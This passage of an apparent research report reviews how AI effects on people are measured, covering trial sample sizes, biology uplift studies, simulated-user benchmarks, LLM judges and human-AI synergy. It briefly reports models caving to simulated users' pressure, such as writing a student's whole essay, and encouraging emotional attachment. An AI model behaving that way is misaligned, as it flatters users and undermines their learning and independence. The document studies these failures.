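Here d is the effect measured in standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is d = 0.2. The threshold α is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and β is the chance of missing an effect of size d. Power is 1 − β, the chance of detecting it. The z values translate these probabilities into distances on the normal curve. For a threshold of 0.05 they are 1.96 and, with 80% power, 0.84. So for d = 0.2:

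n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

With a stricter threshold of 0.005, the first z value rises to 2.81 and the trial needs about 666 people per arm. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Few trials of AI access are this big. The median sample among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners was 110 people, or 55 per arm if there were two equal arms. Solving the formula for d gives:

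d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/55) ≈ 0.53

On the test with a standard deviation of 15, a trial with 55 people per arm would reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more. If the true effect were 3 points, the trial would detect it about 18% of the time. The observed difference has to reach about d = 0.37 to be significant, so any significant gain would be nearly twice the true effect or larger. Readers who see only the small trials that found significant effects will overestimate the effects of AI.

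### Different people, or the same people twice

Hong and colleagues used a between-participants design, in which each person belongs to one arm. Much of the noise in such a trial comes from differences in talent. In a within-participants design, each person works both with and without AI, and the researcher compares people with themselves. If each person gives one score in each condition, and ρ is the correlation between those scores, the total number of people needed is:

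n = 2(1 − ρ)(z_{α/2} + z_β)² / d²

A trial that measures each person under both conditions needs about 196 people in total, compared with 784 for a trial with two separate arms. These figures assume an effect size of d = 0.2, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between each person's two scores, 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05.

When each participant works both with and without the AI, the first condition can affect the second, because a person who learns a method from the AI still knows it when the AI is gone. Researchers can vary the order across participants, which balances this effect but does not remove it. The design is poorly suited to outcomes that build up slowly, such as dependence, because researchers cannot return a participant to the state they were in before months of conversation.

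METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a variant of the randomised trial with 57 software developers. Each developer listed the jobs they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each job to be done with or without AI. The developers listed more than 800 jobs, which gave METR far more to compare than if it had assigned half the developers to work with AI and half without.

However, some developers began to avoid the experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks for this reason. Others declined to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have put them off. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes this probably understates the benefit.

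Randomisation allowed a fair comparison on the jobs that developers submitted, but those jobs no longer represented their normal work, which is a problem of external validity. Some developers also left jobs in the condition without AI unfinished, and one finished none of them. This threatens internal validity because the completed jobs in the two conditions may differ in difficulty. METR considered randomising whole developers instead. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular jobs, but more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

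### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a common standard for the field, with 33 guidelines based on five principles, including construct, internal and external validity. For example, an evaluator who followed them would check that AI had improved a person's reasoning and not just lengthened their essays, keep the model version fixed during the trial, and state which users and tasks the result covers.

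Statistical conclusion validity requires statistical evidence strong enough to support the claim. Even a trial with perfect random assignment can fall short if it is too small or uses a noisy measure. The remaining principle combines transparency, repeatability and verification. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. They can then share their data and code, have an independent party check them, and finally have others repeat the analysis or the whole experiment. Doing well on one principle does not compensate for doing poorly on another.

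The most demanding guideline lowers the p-value threshold for significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. The guidelines also recommend reporting the effect size and its confidence interval, and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of significant or non-significant.

The case for a threshold of 0.005 is that the field is young, researchers have many choices in their analyses, and early mistakes may shape both later work and decisions about releasing models. If 1,000 trials each test a different supposed effect of AI, and only 100 of the effects are real, trials with 80% power will detect 80 of them. At a threshold of 0.05, the trials will also produce 45 false alarms among the other 900, so 36% of the positive findings will be wrong. At 0.005, there will be about 4.5 false alarms, and the share will fall to about 5%. The figure of 100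 is invented, and the stricter threshold would gain much less if most of the supposed effects were real.

The guidelines allow a looser significance threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. When the likely effect size is unknown, the guidelines suggest planning for d = 0.3 to 0.4. With a significance threshold of 0.005 and 80% power, that requires roughly 166 to 296 people per group, several times the 55 that are typical now. Nobody has yet tested the guidelines as a package or shown that following them leads to better research.

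### When missing a risk is worse than a false alarm

A strict significance threshold protects against claiming an effect that isn't there. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* addresses the risk of missing a real effect. It proposes that developers measure harmful capability uplift, or how much more harm a person could do with a model than with existing tools. Overlooking a dangerous model would be worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one, so the framework keeps the threshold at 0.05 and raises the statistical power to at least 95%.

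For d = 0.2, the sample-size formula gives:

| Threshold | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 392 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 650 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 666 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 991 |

So followers of the two approaches would recruit almost the same number of people but interpret the results differently. A p-value of 0.02 would be a warning under the harmful-uplift framework, but it would fall short of the trial guidelines' standard for a new causal claim. Both readings seem reasonable to me only if the reader knows which decision the p-value is meant to inform.

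The framework's main measure is a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. It is easy to understand but unstable when few people succeed. In the biology trial the ratio was 0.79, but it would have been 1.32 if two fewer people in the control arm had succeeded. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, a single success with AI would have made the ratio infinite. The framework treats an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny.

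The framework's advice on negative results is more useful. A non-significant difference doesn't show that a model is safe, so researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, then test whether the data rule it out. The framework's example is a fivefold increase. By that standard, the biology trial was fairly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, because the upper end of its confidence interval was 2.62. The trial didn't rule out a doubling, so it wouldn't reassure someone worried about an effect of that size.

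Researchers can't ask participants to do real harm, so they have to use safe substitute tasks. Under the framework, researchers should show that performance on a substitute predicts performance on the task of concern. The framework includes a method for comparing tasks, but that method still needs testing.

### Testing or describing

Some experimenters doubt that statistical tests suit this kind of research. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT. On the first attempt at a three-day procedure, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without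 it.

This comparison is too small to settle much. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish on the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had finished and nobody else had, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.008, so no result could have met the 0.005 threshold.

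Romero-Severson and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They argue that formal tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI. While preparing the study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Developers could act on this problem, but comparing success rates would have missed it. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

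They still see value in large samples. Their rule of thumb for having enough people to observe a rare success is to divide 1 by the probability that a determined user would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance of giving up calls for about 100 people in the AI group. But if AI enables 1% of people to succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

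Variation between people seems a weak reason to give up on testing. Random assignment exists to deal with that variation, and a trial can still give a meaningful result if it includes more people. In a group of five, one unusually able person can change the overall result, and even a detailed description of that person won't show what they would have done without the AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues have a stronger case when the aim is to find out how AI helps or misleads people. The trial guidelines are consistent with that part of their argument, and recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the scores.

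The biology trial has since shown how useful such records can be. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations. One task began with a planning step done entirely at a computer. According to the original scoring, 56 people in the AI arm got this step right but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and the AI's wrong advice may explain part of the disappointing result.

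Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. People weren't randomly assigned to plan well or badly, and those who planned well may also have been more careful in general. So the notebooks offer a likely explanation for the result, but the estimated effect of AI access still comes from comparing the two arms.

The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This fits a proposal by Romero-Severson and colleagues, who accept that nobody can run a laboratory study for every new model. They suggest running a few large studies, finding the exact points where AI helped or misled people, and turning those points into a benchmark for later models. Such a benchmark would be quick to rerun but, like any static test, would cover only the AI's advice.

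## The case for simulated users and automatic judges

Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks for their biology trial, and a developer that releases several models a year can't run a trial like that on each one. Supporters of simulation propose having one language model play the user and another grade the transcript. The developer could then test every new model in the same thousands of situations before releasing it.

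A fixed script would be even cheaper than a simulated user, but it stops making sense once the model departs from it. For example, the script's next line might be "yes, that one" when the model has just asked a question that line doesn't answer. People can play users and adapt as they go, but *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes human role-play as slow, expensive and inconsistent from one person to the next.

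The case for simulation is also ethical. Without it, a researcher who wanted to learn how a chatbot treats suicidal users would have to let suicidal people talk to one that might treat them badly. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, uses simulated vulnerable users for this reason. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulation lets researchers study risks that don't yet appear in data from real use.

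Simulation offers a way around the missing outcome in a randomised trial. A simulated Ana, unlike the real one, can revise for the same test twice, because she remembers nothing of her first attempt. An evaluator can put her in the same situation with ten different models, or with one model before and after an update. This compares only how the models behave, because a simulated pupil doesn't learn any maths.

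### How ImpactBench works

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released ImpactBench in October 2026 to test how models treat users in areas including mental and physical health, learning, relationships and money. They began with constructs such as emotional dependence. Outside experts contributed some of these, and had to define each one, cite evidence that it matters and describe the behaviour to look for. The rest came from existing benchmarks, including KORA, which covers risks to children.

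Claude Opus 5, a language model, drafted metrics from this material, and the team's own experts revised them. Each metric is a behaviour that an observer could find in a transcript, such as "asks guiding questions" (desirable) or "uses pet names" (undesirable). The 26 benchmarks yielded 809 metrics, of which 460 describe desirable behaviours and 349 undesirable ones.

A second model wrote three scenarios for each metric and adapted each one for a teenager (13 to 17) and an adult, for a total of 4,854. Each scenario gives the simulated user a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden aim of making the model fail, and "anchors", which are things the user must do at particular turns. For instance, a learner might ask the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mention at the third turn that enrolment closes soon. The evaluator checks whether the model still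 invites the learner to think about what they want.

Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user. Before each message, it writes a private plan based on the model's last reply and the next anchor. It is instructed to write short, casual messages, and software adds a few typos. Each conversation lasts at most six turns. Each of the ten models had one conversation per scenario, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

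The anchors seem worth having. Repeated conversations differed on 6.1% of the scenario's objectives with anchors and on 18.9% without them. The researchers found no clear evidence that the hidden aim or the typing errors affected how many failures they detected.

GPT-5.6 Luna then acts as the judge. It receives the transcript, the definition of the behaviour and a rule for handling mixed evidence, such as when a model does something harmful and later takes it back. It receives neither the scenario nor any indication of whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. It states whether the behaviour occurred and gives a short reason. Software then scores the answer as a pass if a desirable behaviour was present or an undesirable one was absent.

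Finally, the researchers calculate the share of conversations each model passed, separately for the two kinds of metric. Anyone who wants to run or change these steps can follow the technical documentation, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*.

### How the ten models behaved

Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Rates of avoiding harmful behaviour varied much more between models, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The weakest area was learning and skill development, where models avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. Under pressure, the model wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations.

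Another conversation shows why supporters want several turns. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer in another city. The model began with a framework for weighing the two jobs. When the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, the model told them to turn the offer down. When the user questioned this, it replied that it had been too certain. Someone who graded only the first or last reply would have seen nothing wrong.

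The 53.1% comes from conversations in which simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so it doesn't mean that chatbots harm people in nearly half of ordinary conversations. The team's experts thought that 70.9% of the conversations they sampled involved significant or extreme pressure. The gap between the harm-avoidance and helpfulness scores also doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful, because the two sets of metrics cover different behaviours.

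Some of the detailed results need even more care. On seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, the ten models failed all 420 times. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric before they blame the models. They also highlight that models offered small steps for users to try themselves 26.7 percentage points less often with teenagers than with adults. With three scenarios and ten models, each metric has 30 conversations per age group, so the difference is eight conversations. Across all the harmful behaviours, models did slightly better with teenagers.

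### Agreement with experts and Cohen's kappa

These figures are useful only if the judge grades transcripts accurately. To check this, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to grade sampled conversations on 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If experts pass 90% of conversations, a judge that passes 90% at random will agree with them 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

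κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a conversation. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa was 0.667, and rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) ≈ 0.50

So chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, as it does whenever one side passes half the conversations. The judge covered two thirds of the distance from there to perfect agreement. These invented counts for 36 conversations reproduce both reported figures:

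| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 15 | 3 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 15 |

If the experts and the judge had each passed 90% of the conversations, the same 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.07.

The real sample may have been just as small. A majority verdict requires several experts per conversation, and only 36 conversations, on four metrics, had more than one. If the 83.3% comes from those, it is 30 out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 92%. Those conversations also used an earlier set of models than the ten in the main results.

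The experts often disagreed about whether a model had supported a learner's own reasoning. When they graded this as pass, borderline or fail, pairs of experts gave the same grade 44.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among two or more raters after correcting for chance, was 0.121, so they agreed little more than chance would predict. A judge that matched the expert majority on this metric would be matching a fairly arbitrary standard.

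A model judge may still match average human judgment more closely than a single person does. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models support human agency, for example by leaving important life decisions to the user. The test is static, with one reply to each of 3,000 simulated requests. In a preregistered check, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 of the replies. The judge agreed with the average human score better than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others (alphas of 0.583 and 0.320). Sturgeon and colleagues note that crowdworkers' scores are not a source of truth about agency either.

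A judge that agrees with experts applies a definition roughly as they would, but the definition itself may still be wrong. The experts who reviewed ImpactBench had doubts about its definitions. They considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure about ten and rejected three. Some asked whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, or whether talking to people online counts as "real-world" social connection.

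The judge's mistakes also affect comparisons between models. Suppose it misjudges one in six of the conversations that should pass and one in six of those that should fail. A model that should pass 80% of the time will score 70%, while a model that should pass 50% of the time will still score 50%. The better model stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the judge is more lenient with some models than with others, their ranking can change too. GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the ten models it graded, and it came second on both kinds of metric, behind another model from the same developer. That could be a fair result, but a judge from a different company would make it easier to believe.

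### Clinicians check a test of suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough check by the developers of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between three leading chatbots and users with varying levels of risk. Six clinicians from Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the test, shared the grading, with three grading each conversation. They assessed five things, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

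The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (alpha 0.77), and the judge agreed with their consensus slightly better (0.81). The judge was weaker on the most harmful category, where it caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put there, depending on which model did the judging. An overall alpha can obscure this weakness because most ratings are less serious.

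Checking the judge against clinicians has already caught a problem. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an earlier judge never gave the worst rating, although clinicians gave it 7% of the time. A developer relying on that judge would have concluded that no chatbot was ever actively damaging.

Bentley and colleagues also had clinicians assess the simulated users. The clinicians found them mostly realistic as people in distress, but found their writing less realistic. The simulated users were instructed how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched these instructions only 36.5% of the time. This is a weakness because users who only hint at their thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. All the clinicians worked for one company, so other clinicians might agree less. Bentley and colleagues don't yet know whether a good score predicts better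 outcomes for real users.

ImpactBench includes 20 metrics adapted from VERA-MH. But ImpactBench uses different scenarios, pass-or-fail grades and a different judge, so the clinicians' results may not apply to it.

### Two judges of companionship

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encourage users who are becoming attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, among them Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In different versions, Ray treats the chatbot as a person, grows fond of it, hands over his decisions to it, or does all three. In a control version he does none of these, so the researchers can separate the effect of his behaviour from the model's usual manner. Eight models each went through all five versions with every character five times, giving 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

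Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). When Singh and colleagues compared each kind of pressure with the control version, the judges' scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons. In seven of those, the judges disagreed about whether the pressure had made the model's behaviour worse or better. These disagreements occurred even though the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, meaning they put the conversations in a similar order, which many researchers would accept as evidence of reliable judging.

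The discrepancy arose because the judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so for only 8.9% and usually gave a 1 instead. If a model kept a firm boundary in the control version and was neutral under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 would record a rise from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.2 might record a 1 both times. A rank correlation is not sensitive to this kind of difference.

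Both judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with Anthropic's two Claude models the least encouraging, so favouritism by the Claude judge probably doesn't explain that result. But the most encouraging model scored 7.1 times as high as the least encouraging one according to the first judge, and 2.4 times as high according to the second. Singh and colleagues trust the order and treat the effect sizes as specific to each judge.

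The same caution seems right for ImpactBench. A judge that used a slightly different definition of flattery could raise or lower the 53.1% for every model while leaving their order much the same. Developers can use such a test to see whether a new model behaves better than the last one, as long as they keep the judge and the simulated user fixed. The test is much less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

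### From conduct to effects

All these tests measure what a model does in a staged conversation, so any effect on a person is an inference, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. Passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent, and six turns are too few for dependence to develop or skills to fade. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

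Their public presentation is less careful. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* introduces an "AI Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. One published comparison gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− for "Overall Impact" and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+, based on scores of 0.71 and 0.69. A parent could easily read these grades as a finding about how the two models affect children, but they reflect a small difference in how the models treated simulated users.

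Real users may also behave differently from simulated ones, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated customers were unreliable stand-ins for real ones. Some developers have checked their results with people, as Singh and colleagues note of AnthroBench, a test of humanlike behaviour in chatbots. But such checks are hardest for the groups researchers most want to simulate. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points out that researchers are least able to tell whether a simulation is right when human data are scarce, and recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses to test on whatever small human samples they can get. Researchers who simulate suicidal users because it would be wrong to experiment on real ones face this problem.

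How much this matters depends on the behaviour. If a user describes a plan for suicide and the chatbot doesn't mention any source of help, a clinician can call that a failure without waiting to see what happens to the user. Linking pet names to dependence takes more evidence. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some of it, which is a reason to screen new models for relationship-seeking behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave it to future research to connect their metrics to outcomes in people.

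## The case for scoring the person and the AI together

A simulated conversation can show that a model writes a student's essay on request, but not whether a real student and the model would write a better essay together than either would alone. Some researchers want that joint result to be the main score.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) base part of their case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* on incentives, arguing that developers work towards whatever the leading benchmarks measure. Most benchmarks test an AI working alone, often against a person working alone, and researchers tend to call a problem solved once the AI wins. Developers therefore keep improving systems that could replace people, and have less reason to work on skills that only matter in a team, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar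 case in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* and proposed "centaur evaluations", where people and AI solve tasks together.

The claim about incentives is plausible but hard to check. Kulveit and colleagues don't test whether new benchmarks would change what companies build, and companies also automate work because customers pay for it. It is easier to check whether the models that do a task best are also the best at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either carry out seven work tasks or write guidance for a weaker model that did the work. The models' rankings at doing and at helping were only modestly correlated, and the best model at doing the work was not the best helper on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models. This is evidence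 that doing and helping are different skills, but the model receiving guidance was always a language model, and people might use the guidance differently.

### Gain and synergy

Suppose a person answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, an AI answers 80, and the two together answer 75. There are two natural ways to score the pair:

gain = pair − person = 75 − 60 = 15

synergy = pair − the better of the two alone = 75 − 80 = −5

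Gain is the same quantity as uplift, which randomised trials of AI access estimate. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis would care about the 15-point gain, while a company that could use the AI alone would care about the 5 points it loses by involving the person.

Synergy is a bad target on its own because it can rise while the pair does worse. If the developer swapped the AI for a worse one that scored 60, and the pair's score fell to 70, synergy would rise from −5 to +10. Evaluators should therefore publish the scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the pair.

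Estimates of synergy are also biased downward when the person and the AI perform about equally well. Suppose each has a true average of 70, and each measured average has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The higher of the two measured averages will be about 71.7 on average (70 + 3/√π), so a pair that also averages 70 will appear to have a synergy of about −1.7. The bias shrinks as the gap between the person's and the AI's true averages grows.

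Haupt and Brynjolfsson want evaluators to count the cost of the team's work as well. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, their project page, expresses the performance of a team using model i as:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

K is the computing budget and L is human time in minutes. The person's score alone is fᵢ(0, L), the AI's is fᵢ(K, 0), and the team's is fᵢ(K, L). Suppose Model A scores 80 alone and 81 with half an hour of a person's help, while Model B scores 70 alone and 85 with the same help. Model A would rank first on a solo benchmark, but a buyer with half an hour to spare should choose Model B. If a second half hour raised Model B's score to 88, the gain would be 0.1 points per extra minute, which the buyer could compare with the cost of the person's time. These figures are invented, and Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own evaluations.

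### An early attempt with GPT-3

Lee and colleagues built HALIE when the leading models were far weaker. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. Their results about these models are outdated, but the design is still useful.

People used the models for five tasks: social conversation, multiple-choice questions, crosswords, summarising text and writing metaphors. The researchers collected 1,015 records of these interactions, each a sequence of states (what was on the screen) and actions (what the person typed or clicked).

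HALIE's measures cover the process as well as the output, include users' views as well as outsiders', and separate quality from preference, such as enjoyment. An ordinary benchmark covers only one of the eight resulting combinations, an outsider's view of the output's quality.

Some rankings changed once people took part. TextBabbage was the least accurate model when it answered nutrition questions alone, but it tied for first place as an assistant. On American foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suspect people were using the models to look up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer directly. These reversals were in the minority, and they might not hold for other questions because each subject had only six. Across all the subjects, people with TextDavinci got 69% right, compared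 with 48% to 54% for the other models.

Which model did best could also depend on the measure. When people wrote metaphors, they edited TextDavinci's suggestions least, but they spent less time and made fewer requests with Davinci. People rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five crossword puzzles, but it led to significantly higher letter accuracy on only one, and on another, people who used it did significantly worse.

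### What pairs achieve on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the paper converted their results into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviations, like d in the sample-size formulas, but with a small correction for small samples. If the scores in the example above had a standard deviation of 15, the synergy of −5 would be a g of about −0.33.

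On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the variation with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
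| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

The wider data showed the same pattern. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

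The type of task mattered too. Synergy was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a piece of writing. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, though, and their confidence interval included zero.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report an update that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, repeating this as new studies appear. In October 2026, the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. The average gain was 0.53 and the average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

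The pattern held despite a large change in technology. But the synergy figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because the other studies never measured the AI alone. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the people in those studies improved on the AI's work or made it worse. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the synergy figure to −0.20. The gain figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the automated pipeline themselves on a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

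Some human-AI pairs do well even though the average is −0.35. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 experiment on managing stock, the human-AI team scored 0.534, while the better of the two baselines scored 0.484. The people in the "human-only" baseline had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so the comparison measures what a language model added to an existing tool.

Experimental design may explain some of the losses. In the 2026 analysis, synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the original review and found that most experiments gave people little opportunity to learn how reliable the AI was. Synergy tended to be higher when people found out whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated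 with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so these findings are weak evidence about causes, but they are good reasons to run new experiments.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

A team's score depends on the person as well as the model, so a developer could get a better result by recruiting people who are good at using AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure that skill separately in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They reanalysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

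They used item response theory to allow for the difficulty of each question, but gave each person two abilities instead of one: θ, the ability to answer questions alone, and κ, the ability to answer them with AI. This model predicted held-out answers more accurately than a model with a single ability.

The correlation between solo ability (θ) and ability with AI (κ) was 0.34, so a straight-line relationship with solo ability accounted for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in ability with AI. But people answered only about three questions alone, which makes solo ability hard to estimate. Among people who answered six, the correlation was 0.64 and the share about 41%. The second estimate seems more reliable, but it still leaves more than half the variation unexplained, so the best unaided performers won't always be the best with AI.

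People also differed less in ability when they had AI. The variance fell from 1.39 to 0.58, so the standard deviation fell by about a third. People with the lowest solo ability gained the most, partly because the strongest had less room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" to mean the improvement over people working alone, which this report calls a gain. They report an average of 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. People alone got 55.5% right, Llama 39% and GPT-4o 71%. Adding the gains to 55.5% puts the pairs at roughly 72% and 80%, so synergy in this report's sense was about 16 points with Llama and 9 with GPT-4o. These figures are rough because they mix raw averages with estimates from a model. The pair with GPT-4o got more answers right despite its lower synergy, which illustrates why synergy shouldn't be the basis for choosing an AI.

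People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so copying its answers doesn't fully explain the gains. To see whether conversation made the difference, Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people worked alone or received fixed advice they couldn't discuss. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The contrast suggests that conversation may have helped, although the two datasets also involved different tasks and AI systems.

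Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model rate people's prompts for signs that they were thinking about what the AI knew. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the link between ratings and solo performance was uncertain. This doesn't establish that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the better performance, because a clear prompt may get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking.

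The practical lesson for benchmark builders is to assign people to models at random and to measure how well each person works with AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider this skill a particularly important source of confusion in team scores, and want researchers to start work early on measuring it.

### What a team test would record

Kulveit and colleagues propose three groups of measures. The first is task performance, which includes the quality of the work and the time it takes. The second is outcomes for the person, such as what they learn, how much mental effort they spend, whether they rely on the AI appropriately and whether they feel in control. The third is the fluency of the collaboration, including how much the person and the AI have to communicate and how well they recover from misunderstandings.

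Evaluators would choose and weight the measures to suit the work. If an AI advises a doctor, how well the doctor overrides bad advice would matter a lot. If a person supervises an automated system, their ability to stay attentive and catch errors would matter more.

Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping solo tests as the first of three tiers. Cheap solo benchmarks would screen a model's basic abilities. Developers would then use stand-ins for human partners to improve how the model collaborates. Studies with real people would come last, mainly for systems close to release.

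*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark that would fit the middle tier. Each model first attempts a task alone with all the facts. If it fails, the task doesn't count towards its score, because a later failure in a team would reveal nothing about teamwork. In most tasks, the model then works with two versions of a scripted partner, one that behaves well and one that presents some difficulty. In tests of conflict, for example, a model scores 1 for meeting all the task's goals, 0.5 for holding firm without meeting them all and 0 for giving in. Such a test is easy to repeat, but scripted partners, unlike people, don't get tired or learn.

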